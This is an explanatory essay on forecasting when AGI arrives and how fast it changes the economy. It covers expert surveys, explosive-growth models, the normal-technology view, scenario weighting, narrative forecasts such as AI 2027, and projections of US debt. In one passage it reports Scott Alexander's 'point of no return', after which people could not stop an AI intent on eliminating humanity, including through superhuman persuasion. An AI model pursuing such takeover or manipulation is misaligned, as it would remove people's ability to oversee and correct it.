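AI may be able to manage its own adoption, unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories that used them. A company that bought computers in the 1980s needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software, and might not have wanted to hire all those people. AGI could do their work itself. In Alexander's example, a company signs a contract, and the next day the AI starts connecting itself to the company's systems and planning staff training.

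AI has also spread faster than the personal computer in nearly every way so far. For instance, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same age. Alexander halves the computer's 20 years to get his median of 10.

Regulation may delay AI less than its critics expect. Alexander estimates that regulation delayed Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years, even though they can kill people. Using AI in many office jobs requires no government approval, and success there would give regulators evidence about jobs that do.

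AI that can install itself would largely solve the shortage of technical staff, but it helps less with the other obstacles. An AI can write a plan for reorganising a hospital, but doctors, insurers and courts still have to accept it. The delay between AI becoming capable and work changing will probably be short in accounting software and long in surgery.

### What economists and AI experts expect

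Karger and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how experts see the gap between AI becoming capable and society changing. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The participants, who were paid, spent an average of about eight hours on the questions.

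Respondents first gave probabilities to three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow.** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

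AI counted as having an ability only if it could match people's current cost and reliability. The descriptions covered what AI could do, not how widely it was used, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about the delay between capability and widespread use.

The economists gave the rapid case an average probability of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The groups then forecast the American economy of 2050, first taking all possibilities into account and then assuming the rapid case. The growth figures are annual averages for 2045 to 2049.

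| Group | Growth: everything weighed / rapid | Participation: everything weighed / rapid | Wealth held by richest 10%: everything weighed / rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60.0% / 54.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 74.5% / 75.0% |
| Public | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 57.7% | 75.0% / 80.0% |

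Even in the rapid case, the economists' median forecasts are within the range the United States has already seen. Growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973, labor force participation was below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. But small differences in growth compound, so the rapid case gives an economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050, a quarter larger than the $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast.

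The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. The economists' 80% range for growth in the rapid case runs from 1% to 7%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45% by 2050 if progress were rapid.

The survey also asked what share of American working hours generative AI will assist, which is an almost direct measure of diffusion. The share was about 3% in 2024. If progress is rapid, the economists expect it to reach 24% in 2030 and 62% in 2050. A straight line between those two forecasts crosses 50% in about 2043, some 13 years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks. Assisting with an hour of work is much easier than doing it, so the gap implied by the economists' forecasts is longer than Alexander's median of 10 years, probably much longer.

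Their written reasons fit that reading. Respondents most often cited slow and uneven adoption, with electricity, cars and computers as precedents. Others cited ageing, trade wars, climate change and shortages of energy and chips, and several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The fifth of respondents who expected the fastest growth wrote mostly about scientific breakthroughs, which they thought would outweigh these obstacles.

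Economists also expect workers to receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. They put labour's share of output at 55.5% in 2025 and forecast that it will fall to 45% by 2050 in the rapid case, while AI experts forecast 40%. Among economists, 72% supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 14% wanted a federal job guarantee, which 57% of the public favoured.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

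Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how quickly AI's abilities will improve, and much less about how the economy would respond. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance (a measure of spread) in the economists' forecasts.

They imagined drawing a forecast at random by picking an AI scenario according to the economists' probabilities, then an economist, then an outcome from the range that economist gave for that scenario. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this exercise. The table shows how much each of four sources contributes to the spread of the results.

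| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 | Wealth share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% | 79.0% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty across scenarios | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Disagreement between economists across scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

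Most of the spread in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do accounts for 16.1% of the spread, and disagreement about AI progress accounts for 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects.

A short calculation shows why the scenarios matter so little. If the rapid case has probability *p* and raises expected growth by *d* percentage points, the variance between scenarios is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². With *p* at 0.14 and *d* at about 1, that gives

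0.14 × 0.86 × 1² ≈ 0.12.

The total variance for 2030 growth is about 2.2, so differences between the scenarios account for about 5% of it, as in the table. The share is small because these economists expect even the rapid scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth. Someone who expected it to add 20 points, with the same uncertainty within each scenario, would get a share above 90%.

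Cunningham's position looks stronger when published models are compared. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add no more than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. According to Cunningham, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, with labour costs falling by 27% on each. Since labour is a little over half of all costs, the total gain is about 0.7% in ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh instead assumed that AI would do every task within 20 years. In their model, growth reaches 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%. Most of the difference between the two results comes from assumptions about what AI will do. But Acemoglu's 23% depends on what is profitable as well as what is possible, so even these assumptions are partly about economics.

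The survey is weak on this point because its scenarios specify AI's abilities only for 2030. Two economists who both assume the rapid scenario may imagine very different AI in 2050, and the resulting difference in their forecasts would look like disagreement about the economy. This problem largely doesn't affect the 2030 results, which show the same pattern. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that each scenario combined mental tasks with robotics, so respondents may have pictured different mixtures of the two. They found from the written answers that most respondents who departed from the descriptions assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

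The sample is another reason for caution, since only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the responses to correct for this. Only two came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had hoped to recruit. The survey website displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts toward past values. For the variance calculation, the researchers dropped between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because they contained inconsistent answers.

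Still, a separate panel in February 2026 supports the main result. Its respondents gave rapid progress a higher probability, yet their economic forecasts were nearly the same. News of faster AI progress may therefore change economists' predictions very little unless it also changes their views on how capable AI affects an economy.

### The case for explosive growth

Some forecasts are far from the survey's medians. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year and that the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the highest and lowest published forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

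*Explosive growth* usually means world output rises by more than 30% in a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add that output must be 30% above its highest earlier level, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. They thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 were about even. They also summarise a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, who tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

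Their main argument is that AI could restart a feedback loop that sped up growth for most of history. A richer world could feed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas made the world richer. The loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children and extra wealth no longer produced extra workers. If AI can replace workers, companies can again turn wealth into labor by spending their profits on more AI.

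In the simplest version, output is *A* × *K*^β, where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is all capital including AI workers, and β is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth keeps accelerating if β plus the responsiveness of technology to research is above 1. Bloom and colleagues, whose work sceptics cite to show that ideas are getting harder to find, put that responsiveness at about 0.32, so growth would keep accelerating if β were above 0.68. Many economists would put β near 1, because a second factory with an identical workforce should produce as much as the first.

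A separate argument needs no new technology at all. Suppose a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3 × 10²² a year. At 2023 prices, a dollar of AI hardware performed about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year, so a machine equal to one worker would cost

(3 × 10²²) ÷ (2 × 10¹⁸) = $15,000.

In their model, growth passes 30% if this cost is below $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of income that society saves and invests. At $15,000, *s* has to be at least 20%, which is normal for a Western country. But if the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the machine costs $150,000 and society would have to invest its entire income. Hardware does get cheaper, and if its price halves every 2.5 years, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, it falls tenfold in about eight years. The calculation leaves out robots and assumes that someone has written software as efficient as the brain.

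Even incomplete automation could be enough. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks almost without limit and people do the remaining 10%. Workers would all move to those tasks, so each would get ten times as much labour. With a typical estimate of how badly the scarce tasks hold back the rest, output rises a hundredfold. Whether that counts as explosive depends on the diffusion gap:

- over 17 years, a hundredfold rise is about 31% a year;
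- over 40 years, the time that factories needed for electricity, it is about 12% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their least robust argument and accept that long delays are possible. They also note that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, so the supply of such workers would not have been "without limit".

They doubt that regulation would prevent explosive growth. They expect control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed proliferation without ending it, because countries that held back would fall behind in wealth and weapons. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and the government repealed the bans.

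The mathematics is sound, but it applies to an economy in which AI can replace people, which nobody has yet observed. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they are applying growth models well outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Erdil later led the work on GATE, an Epoch AI model that produces 30% growth by 2035 with its default settings, but said he didn't expect American growth to average that much over the next ten years.

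### The case that institutions set the pace

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor published the best-known statement of the opposite view, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people adopt at a human pace, rather than something like a separate species that arrives and takes over. They use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet.

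In his 2026 talk for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan distinguishes four achievements that people often conflate: AI that improves itself, AI with humanlike intelligence, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none implies the others. A company could automate its own research and still not cure cancer, because testing a treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. He concludes that no laboratory milestone will put everyone out of work. By the same reasoning, he thinks existing models would transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved, as people gradually removed the obstacles to using them.

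He also doubts that automating tasks eliminates jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, predicted a decade ago that radiologists would soon almost disappear. Since then, radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically and their numbers have instead grown, partly because faster and cheaper scans increased demand. Almost ten years ago, AI could already translate nearly as well as people, but employment of translators has stayed roughly stable.

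Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improving AI seriously. But they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities do. They reject both the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and the view that society should protect its present institutions from disruption. For example, if clinical trials delay cures, they want to know how to make trials faster.

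The delay between AI becoming capable and society changing depends partly on policy. Reform could shorten it and a political backlash could lengthen it, so a forecaster can't simply assume it will last as long as it did for electricity.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers on open-ended problems, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

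The case for slow change is strongest for work that involves patients, courts or heavy machinery, and weaker for work done entirely on computers, where a new company can organise itself around AI from the start. Narayanan says his framework holds unless a discontinuity, such as self-improving AI, makes the future unlike the past.

Delay alone can't keep growth ordinary. If AI eventually multiplies output a hundredfold, growth would be four times as fast as today's even if adaptation took 40 years. For AI to add only one percentage point a year over that period, it would have to multiply output by only about 1.5 in total. So anyone who expects ordinary growth to continue has to argue that bottlenecks permanently limit how much AI can add, as well as delaying it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of argument when they claim that many tasks, such as weather forecasting, have natural limits,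 but they have given far more evidence for the delay than for the limit.

### Adoption, productivity and growth in late 2026

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). Gallup found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026). In a McKinsey report, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before (*The state of AI in 2026*, August 2026).

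Productivity has not accelerated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy grew much faster in that quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3%. Axios attributed the latest upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the construction of AI infrastructure.

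Supporters of the normal-technology view can point to the gap between the 53% and the 16%, and to the flat profit figure. Many people have tried AI, but few have built their working day around it, and most companies have yet to gain from it. This pattern should appear when people adopt a technology before reorganising work around it, and the adoption of electricity followed a similar pattern for decades.

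Someone who expects explosive growth can accept all of these numbers. The theory concerns AI that can broadly replace workers, which companies don't yet have, so it doesn't predict unusual productivity in 2026. It does predict heavy investment in computing beforehand, and that has happened. But investors also spent heavily on railways and fibre-optic cable without causing explosive growth, and building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later uses it well. One quarter at 4.3% is therefore poor evidence of what AI does to an economy.

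The two views make different predictions only once AI can do most knowledge work. If that happens and productivity is still growing by 2% a year a decade later, explosive growth will look much less likely. If productivity growth instead passes 5% within two or three years, electricity will have been a bad precedent.

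## Combining date, speed and lag into one forecast

Once a forecaster has estimated when AGI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be and how long the diffusion gap will last, one rule combines them. She divides the future into scenarios, multiplies the probability of each by the outcome she expects in it, and adds up the results:

forecast = *p*₁ × *x*₁ + *p*₂ × *x*₂ + *p*₃ × *x*₃ + …

Here *p* is the probability of a scenario and *x* is the outcome expected in it. For a yes-or-no question, *x* is the probability of a yes in that scenario.

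The scenarios must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. Forecasters can easily break the second condition by listing a fast and a slow takeoff but forgetting that there may be no takeoff. Each *x* should also be a mean, because the rule is only approximate for medians.

### Half of knowledge work by the end of 2037

Scott Alexander's figures on Astral Codex Ten can be used to estimate roughly how likely AI is to be doing at least half of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2037. He gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He gives the diffusion gap a 25% chance of lasting less than 3 years and a 50% chance of lasting less than 10. In the calculation below, I take "by 2027" to mean by the end of that year, and assume that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

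Two combinations are sure to meet the deadline:

- AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and the gap is under 10 years: 0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5%.
- AGI arrives between 2028 and 2034 and the gap is under 3 years: 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%.

Together they give about 19%. This is a minimum, because AGI in 2029 with a seven-year gap would also count, as would AGI in 2035 with very quick adoption. Spreading Alexander's probabilities evenly between his dates gives a total of about 23%.

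The same method gives only about a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.25) that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and takes over half of knowledge work within three years. Someone who concludes from "25% by 2027" that office employment has a 25% chance of collapsing that year has ignored the lag between AGI's arrival and its effect on jobs.

### Why the date and the gap are related

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the length of the gap is statistically independent of the date of AGI. Without that assumption, Alexander's figures allow a total probability of anywhere from 0% to 50% for the two combinations. The total is 0% if every arrival by 2034 is followed by a gap of more than ten years. It is 50% if AGI by 2027 is always followed by a gap of three to ten years and AGI between 2028 and 2034 is always followed by a shorter one. Neither extreme is likely, but the total can change substantially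 with this assumption, which forecasters seldom state.

There is good reason to expect early AGI to spread quickly. Alexander's main argument for an early date is that AI might speed up its own development. If it does, it would probably also pass human level soon afterwards, and he thinks a superintelligent AI could organise its own adoption well enough to overcome the obstacles.

But society would also be least prepared for AGI if it came early. Regulators would have had little time to write rules. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028, so AGI might also be too expensive to run for half the workforce. If AGI came in 2040, offices would already have spent fifteen years reorganising around weaker AI.

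Alexander's other estimates suggest that he doesn't treat the delays as independent. He defines a "point of no return", after which people could not plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He thinks this probably requires at least superhuman AI that has spread widely, or a stronger AI that has spread less. He gives superhuman AI a 75% chance of arriving within ten years of AGI, and wide diffusion a 50% chance. If the two were independent, the chance of both within ten years would be about 38%. He puts the point of no return at 50%, which implies that he thinks the two tend to happen together, or that other routes, such as an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion, add substantially to the probability. He calls the number a "hand-wavey attempt" to multiply the others, so it is weak evidence of what he believes, but readers can check any set of estimates this way.

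The simplest way to handle the relationship is to put takeoff speed into the calculation. Suppose that if AGI arrives by the end of 2027, fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely. Suppose also that the gap has an 80% chance of being under ten years after a fast takeoff and a 40% chance after a slow one. The chance of a gap under ten years is then

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%,

instead of Alexander's 50%. These inputs are invented, and a forecaster who thinks unprepared institutions matter more than superhuman AI should use a figure below 50%.

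### The same question if AGI is likely in 2027

Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. A SAR can replace AI researchers but not necessarily accountants or lawyers, so their date can't simply be substituted for Alexander's. However, they also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks will arrive before 2028, and such an AI would easily meet his threshold.

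A timeline centred on 2027 might therefore give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year and, as a further assumption, an 80% chance by the end of 2034. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a serious, deliberate slowdown, which would cut those figures to 10% and 50%. The last two columns of the table show the minimum probability that AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2037.

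| Timeline | AGI by end of 2027 | AGI by end of 2034 | Gap unrelated to date | Gap often shorter after early AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's | 25% | 50% | 19% | 21% |
| Centred on 2027, no slowdown | 50% | 80% | 33% | 38% |
| Centred on 2027, slowdown possible | 38% | 71% | 27% | 31% |

Doubling the chance of AGI by 2027 less than doubles the answer, from 19% to 33%. Even if AGI were certain to arrive at the end of 2027, the answer would be only 50%, because Alexander thinks there is a 50% chance that the gap will last more than ten years. Someone who expects adaptation to take decades, as Arvind Narayanan does, might put the chance of a gap under ten years at 10%. Her answer would then be only 10%, even if she were certain that AGI would arrive at the end of 2027.

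### Economists' forecast of the labour force

Karger and colleagues asked economists for a forecast under each scenario and an overall forecast, so a reader can compare the rule with people's answers. The economists' scenario forecasts for the share of American adults in the labour force in 2050 were 59.2%, 57.0% and 55.0%. Weighted by probability, these average about 57.6%, while the overall forecast was 58.3%. Using this average means assuming that the scenarios, which describe AI in 2030, cover every possibility that matters for 2050.

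Now suppose that the evidence from 2026 persuades a forecaster to raise the rapid scenario from 14% to 50% and to shrink the other two in proportion. Participation falls only to about 56.5%. A shortcut shows why. The forecast changes by the change in probability multiplied by the difference between the rapid scenario and the average of the others:

0.36 × (58.0 − 55.0) ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

That is about 3 million workers in 2050. If the forecaster expected participation of 45.5% in the rapid scenario, the low end of the economists' range, the same change in probability would lower her forecast by 4.5 percentage points, or about 13 million workers. A large change in the AI assumption has little effect on a forecast if the forecaster thinks AI will have little effect on the outcome. Two people who disagree about jobs should compare their figures for the rapid scenario before arguing about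 timelines.

### Combining the answers of several people

The rule can fail for a group's medians. A separate panel that answered the same questions in February 2026 included 51 computer scientists. The computer scientists' median forecasts for participation in 2050 were 59.2% with slow AI progress, 56.2% with moderate progress and 50.0% with rapid progress. Their median overall forecast was 59.3%, higher than all three. One person couldn't consistently give those four answers, because an average can't be higher than every number in it.

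The group can, because each median may come from a different person, and a median doesn't depend on how extreme the other answers are. A quarter of the computer scientists expected participation of 30% or less in the rapid scenario, and the median would be the same if they had said 45%. Some respondents may also have been inconsistent. In the main survey, Karger and colleagues looked for contradictory answers and invited the respondents to revise them.

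A safer method is to apply the rule to each person's answers and only then average across people. Karger and colleagues illustrate their statistics with two imaginary forecasters of economic growth:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

The average of the two overall forecasts is about 3.6%. Averaging each column first gives a 25% chance of 7.0% growth and a 75% chance of 2.2%, or 3.4% overall. That is too low because it ignores that forecaster A both thinks rapid progress is more likely and expects more growth from it. The error is small here, but it would be large in a group that included both believers in explosive growth by 2030 and people who expect neither rapid progress nor much effect from it.

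### How a median hides a minority case

Suppose an economist accepts the panel's 14% chance of rapid AI progress but agrees with the advocates of explosive growth about what would follow. She expects output to grow by 30% a year in the rapid scenario and by about 2.3% otherwise, which is the weighted average of the panel's slow and moderate forecasts for the late 2020s. Her mean forecast is

0.14 × 30% + 0.86 × 2.3% ≈ 6.2%.

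Her median is close to 2.3% because she puts 86% of her probability there. Adding as much ordinary uncertainty about growth as the panel expressed raises the median only to about 2.6%. If she published only the median, her forecast would look almost the same as that of a colleague who thought explosive growth was impossible.

A median can also change abruptly. If the economist treats each outcome as a single number, her median stays at 2.3% until the probability of rapid progress passes 50%, then jumps to 30%. The mean rises steadily and is already about 16% when the probability reaches 49%.

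Compounding the mean growth rate can also mislead. Over ten years, an economy growing at 6.2% a year would become 1.8 times as large. In her two scenarios it would become either 1.26 or 13.8 times as large, and the probability-weighted average of those is about 3.0. To forecast output, tax revenue or the number of workers, she should calculate that quantity in each scenario and average the results, rather than averaging the growth rates first.

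Medians hide the views of a minority of forecasters, as well as less likely outcomes. The median AI expert in the survey forecast annual growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, but a quarter expected 10% or more. Karger and colleagues preferred medians for their main results, citing research suggesting that they may be more accurate. The research also suggests that pooling everyone's full distributions can produce a poorly calibrated forecast even when each person is well calibrated. They published the pooled distributions too, because only those show the disagreement.

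### When to report the scenarios separately

A single number is enough when the scenarios lead to similar outcomes or when someone needs one figure for a budget. The participation forecasts are close enough that the combined figure of 57.6% misleads few readers, provided they also see the range. Averaging the growth forecasts of 2.3% and 30% would mislead nearly everyone because they are so far apart.

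Forecasters should also separate the scenarios when each calls for a different decision. Karger and colleagues point out that gradual changes to existing policies may be adequate if AI progress is slow. If it is rapid, planners can't prepare only for the median, because the possible outcomes include a deep fall in the number of people working. A retraining programme sized for the average of the two scenarios would be too large if progress is slow and far too small if it is rapid.

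*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a paper from the policy research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), goes further and advises planners to spend less effort on precise probabilities. It compares planning for AGI to planning for a war over Taiwan. Defence planners disagree about how likely such a war is, but they prepare for it anyway. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have not received enough preparation.

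Sarma and colleagues also argue that officials ignore many forecasts because they can rarely tell from a forecast what difference their own decisions would make. A minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a new law would make it 10% or 30%. They therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how the date of AGI would change with more investment or an international agreement. In the weighting rule, such a decision can change the probabilities, the outcomes or both, and readers can't see which from a single average.

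Their advice helps planners choose which scenarios to prepare for, but not how much to spend on each. A finance ministry with limited money can't prepare equally for a scenario with a 1% chance and one with a 40% chance. It needs at least rough probabilities and signs that would make it change them. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such signs: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise scenarios in which AGI comes late. Anthropic put the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision at 26% in August 2026, so the second sign may not be far off, at least at that company.

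### Writing one detailed story

Some forecasters write a single year-by-year story of the future instead of weighing many scenarios. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025 and which ends in a takeoff during 2027.

One of these, from early 2025, runs to 2040. In it, AI becomes superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research in 2028. It keeps improving, but its research still depends on experiments that need a lot of computing power, and greater intelligence makes less and less difference to the rest of the world. Years later, people still make the important strategic decisions but rely on AI for more and more of the work. The writer chose to make specific guesses instead of describing general trends.

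Readers could question the guesses. One reader noticed that the economy in the story was growing by only 5% a year and wondered why there had been no takeoff. The explanation came later in the story, where AI was still only about as good as people at long tasks with no clear measure of success. The reader then asked why AI companies would have failed to teach it those skills by the 2030s. A table that listed "5% growth" beside "superhuman AI researchers" would have needed the same explanation, but its writer could have left it out.

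Robot factories in the same story are on course to cover Mars by 2055. A reader calculated that factories starting with one square mile would need about 26 doublings, or roughly one a year, to cover the planet's surface of about 55 million square miles. The reader thought this rate was reasonable for technology slightly better than today's, but much too slow if AI far beyond human ability had redesigned the factories. Because the story gave a specific date, the reader could see what it assumed about how far technology would advance.

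A story can also suggest a scenario a forecaster has left out. Three writers answered *AI 2027* with a future in which AI learns to do anything that most people can do on a computer, but never becomes more intelligent than a very bright person, because that would take more computing power than anyone could afford. The danger in this future is AI-made entertainment so absorbing that people lose their ambition. A forecaster who had considered only a fast and a slow route to superintelligence would have given this scenario no probability.

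Stories also help forecasters think about how the arrival date affects the lag in adoption. A writer who puts AGI in 2028 has to describe what regulators, unions and competitors do in 2029, and so has to decide whether an early arrival makes adoption faster or slower.

### Why detail persuades

Every detail makes a story less probable, because two things can't both happen more often than either happens alone. Suppose a story depends on ten developments, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

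0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

With twenty such developments, it is about 1%.

Readers tend to find a forecast more believable when it includes more events, even though adding an event cannot make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people at a forecasting conference how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its version required an extra event, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine. A story about AI has the same effect. Each event explains the next, so the reader sees how well the events fit together without counting how many could have gone differently.

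Writers of stories about AGI usually follow the path they consider most likely, and the most likely year for AGI often comes before the median. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030. Readers who mistake a story's date for the writer's median can therefore think the writer expects AGI sooner than he does.

A wrong detail doesn't discredit the whole story, however. The story about absorbing entertainment predicted that a particular Anthropic model would score just over 50% on a difficult reasoning test in November 2025, but a Google model scored 45%. The company was wrong, but the forecast of how capable AI would be was only slightly too high. Specific predictions also make a story easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace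 in *AI 2027*, and later revised that to about 75%.

A forecast therefore depends on the probability of the broad scenario a story illustrates, such as "AI reaches human level by 2030 but is not superintelligent by 2040". A forecaster might give that scenario 15%, even though the exact story has almost no chance of coming true. She can test the outcome she has assumed for each scenario by writing a page or two of story about it. If she can't explain why an economy full of superhuman researchers grows by only 5% a year, she should revise that growth rate before she argues about the scenario's probability.

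## What changes in forecasts of debt, population, climate and interest rates

Official forecasters publish many of the inputs behind their projections, so a reader can change the ones AI would affect and recalculate the results. Public debt is the easiest place to start because one equation covers most of the calculation.

### Public debt

CBO projects that US federal debt held by the public will rise from 101% of gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's yearly output) in 2026 to 120% in 2036. *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, by CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, uses CBO's figures through 2056, when the debt reaches $168 trillion.

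CBO assumes AI will add a modest 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the coming decade, as Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). CBO has published no figure for later years, so readers can't tell what it assumes about AI for the last two-thirds of the projection.

The small figure fits the evidence so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that AI's effect on productivity growth still appeared small in mid-2026. CBO also assumes, in *By the Numbers* (2026), that wages will stay at about 42% of GDP while corporate profits fall from 11.3% in 2025 to 10.0% in the 2030s. But if AI took over much of people's work, income would probably shift from wages to profits.

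To see what faster growth would do, take the equation for debt as a percentage of GDP:

debt next year = debt this year × (1 + *r*) ÷ (1 + *g*) + primary deficit.

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation), *g* is real growth, and the primary deficit is government spending minus revenue, leaving out interest. CBO expects a primary deficit of 2.6% of GDP this year and 2.1% in 2036. It also expects the government to pay about 4.4% on ten-year bonds in the 2030s, with consumer prices rising 2.3% a year. A 2% primary deficit and a 2% real rate are therefore reasonable round numbers. Starting from a debt of 100% of GDP, they give:

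| Growth | Real interest rate | Debt after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2% | 159% |
| 3.5% | 2% | 112% |
| 3.5% | 4% | 166% |
| 1.7% for 15 years, then 3.5% | 2% | 136% |

According to Karger and colleagues, government agencies and private forecasters usually forecast the lower growth rate for the long run, and their economists forecast the higher one if AI progresses rapidly. Over 30 years, the first row gives 172%, close to CBO's 175%.

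With the primary deficit fixed, the change in debt as a share of GDP depends only on the ratio of (1 + *r*) to (1 + *g*). If growth rises from 1.7% to 3.5% and the real interest rate rises from 2% to about 3.8%, debt still ends at 159% of GDP. CBO expects faster productivity growth to raise interest rates by roughly the same amount, so on this equation alone AI would hardly reduce the debt ratio.

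Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower debt by 39 percentage points of GDP after 30 years, even with higher interest rates. About 30 of those points come from a smaller primary deficit, because government spending wouldn't keep up with the economy. For instance, Social Security payments to retirees rise with prices, not wages. Higher revenue relative to GDP contributes 2 points. The remaining 7 are the net effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt.

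They worked through several cases without giving any of them a probability:

| Extra productivity growth a year | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| None (CBO's projection) | Nobody | 175% |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 136% |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 126% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 81% |
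| 1 point, with large permanent job losses | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

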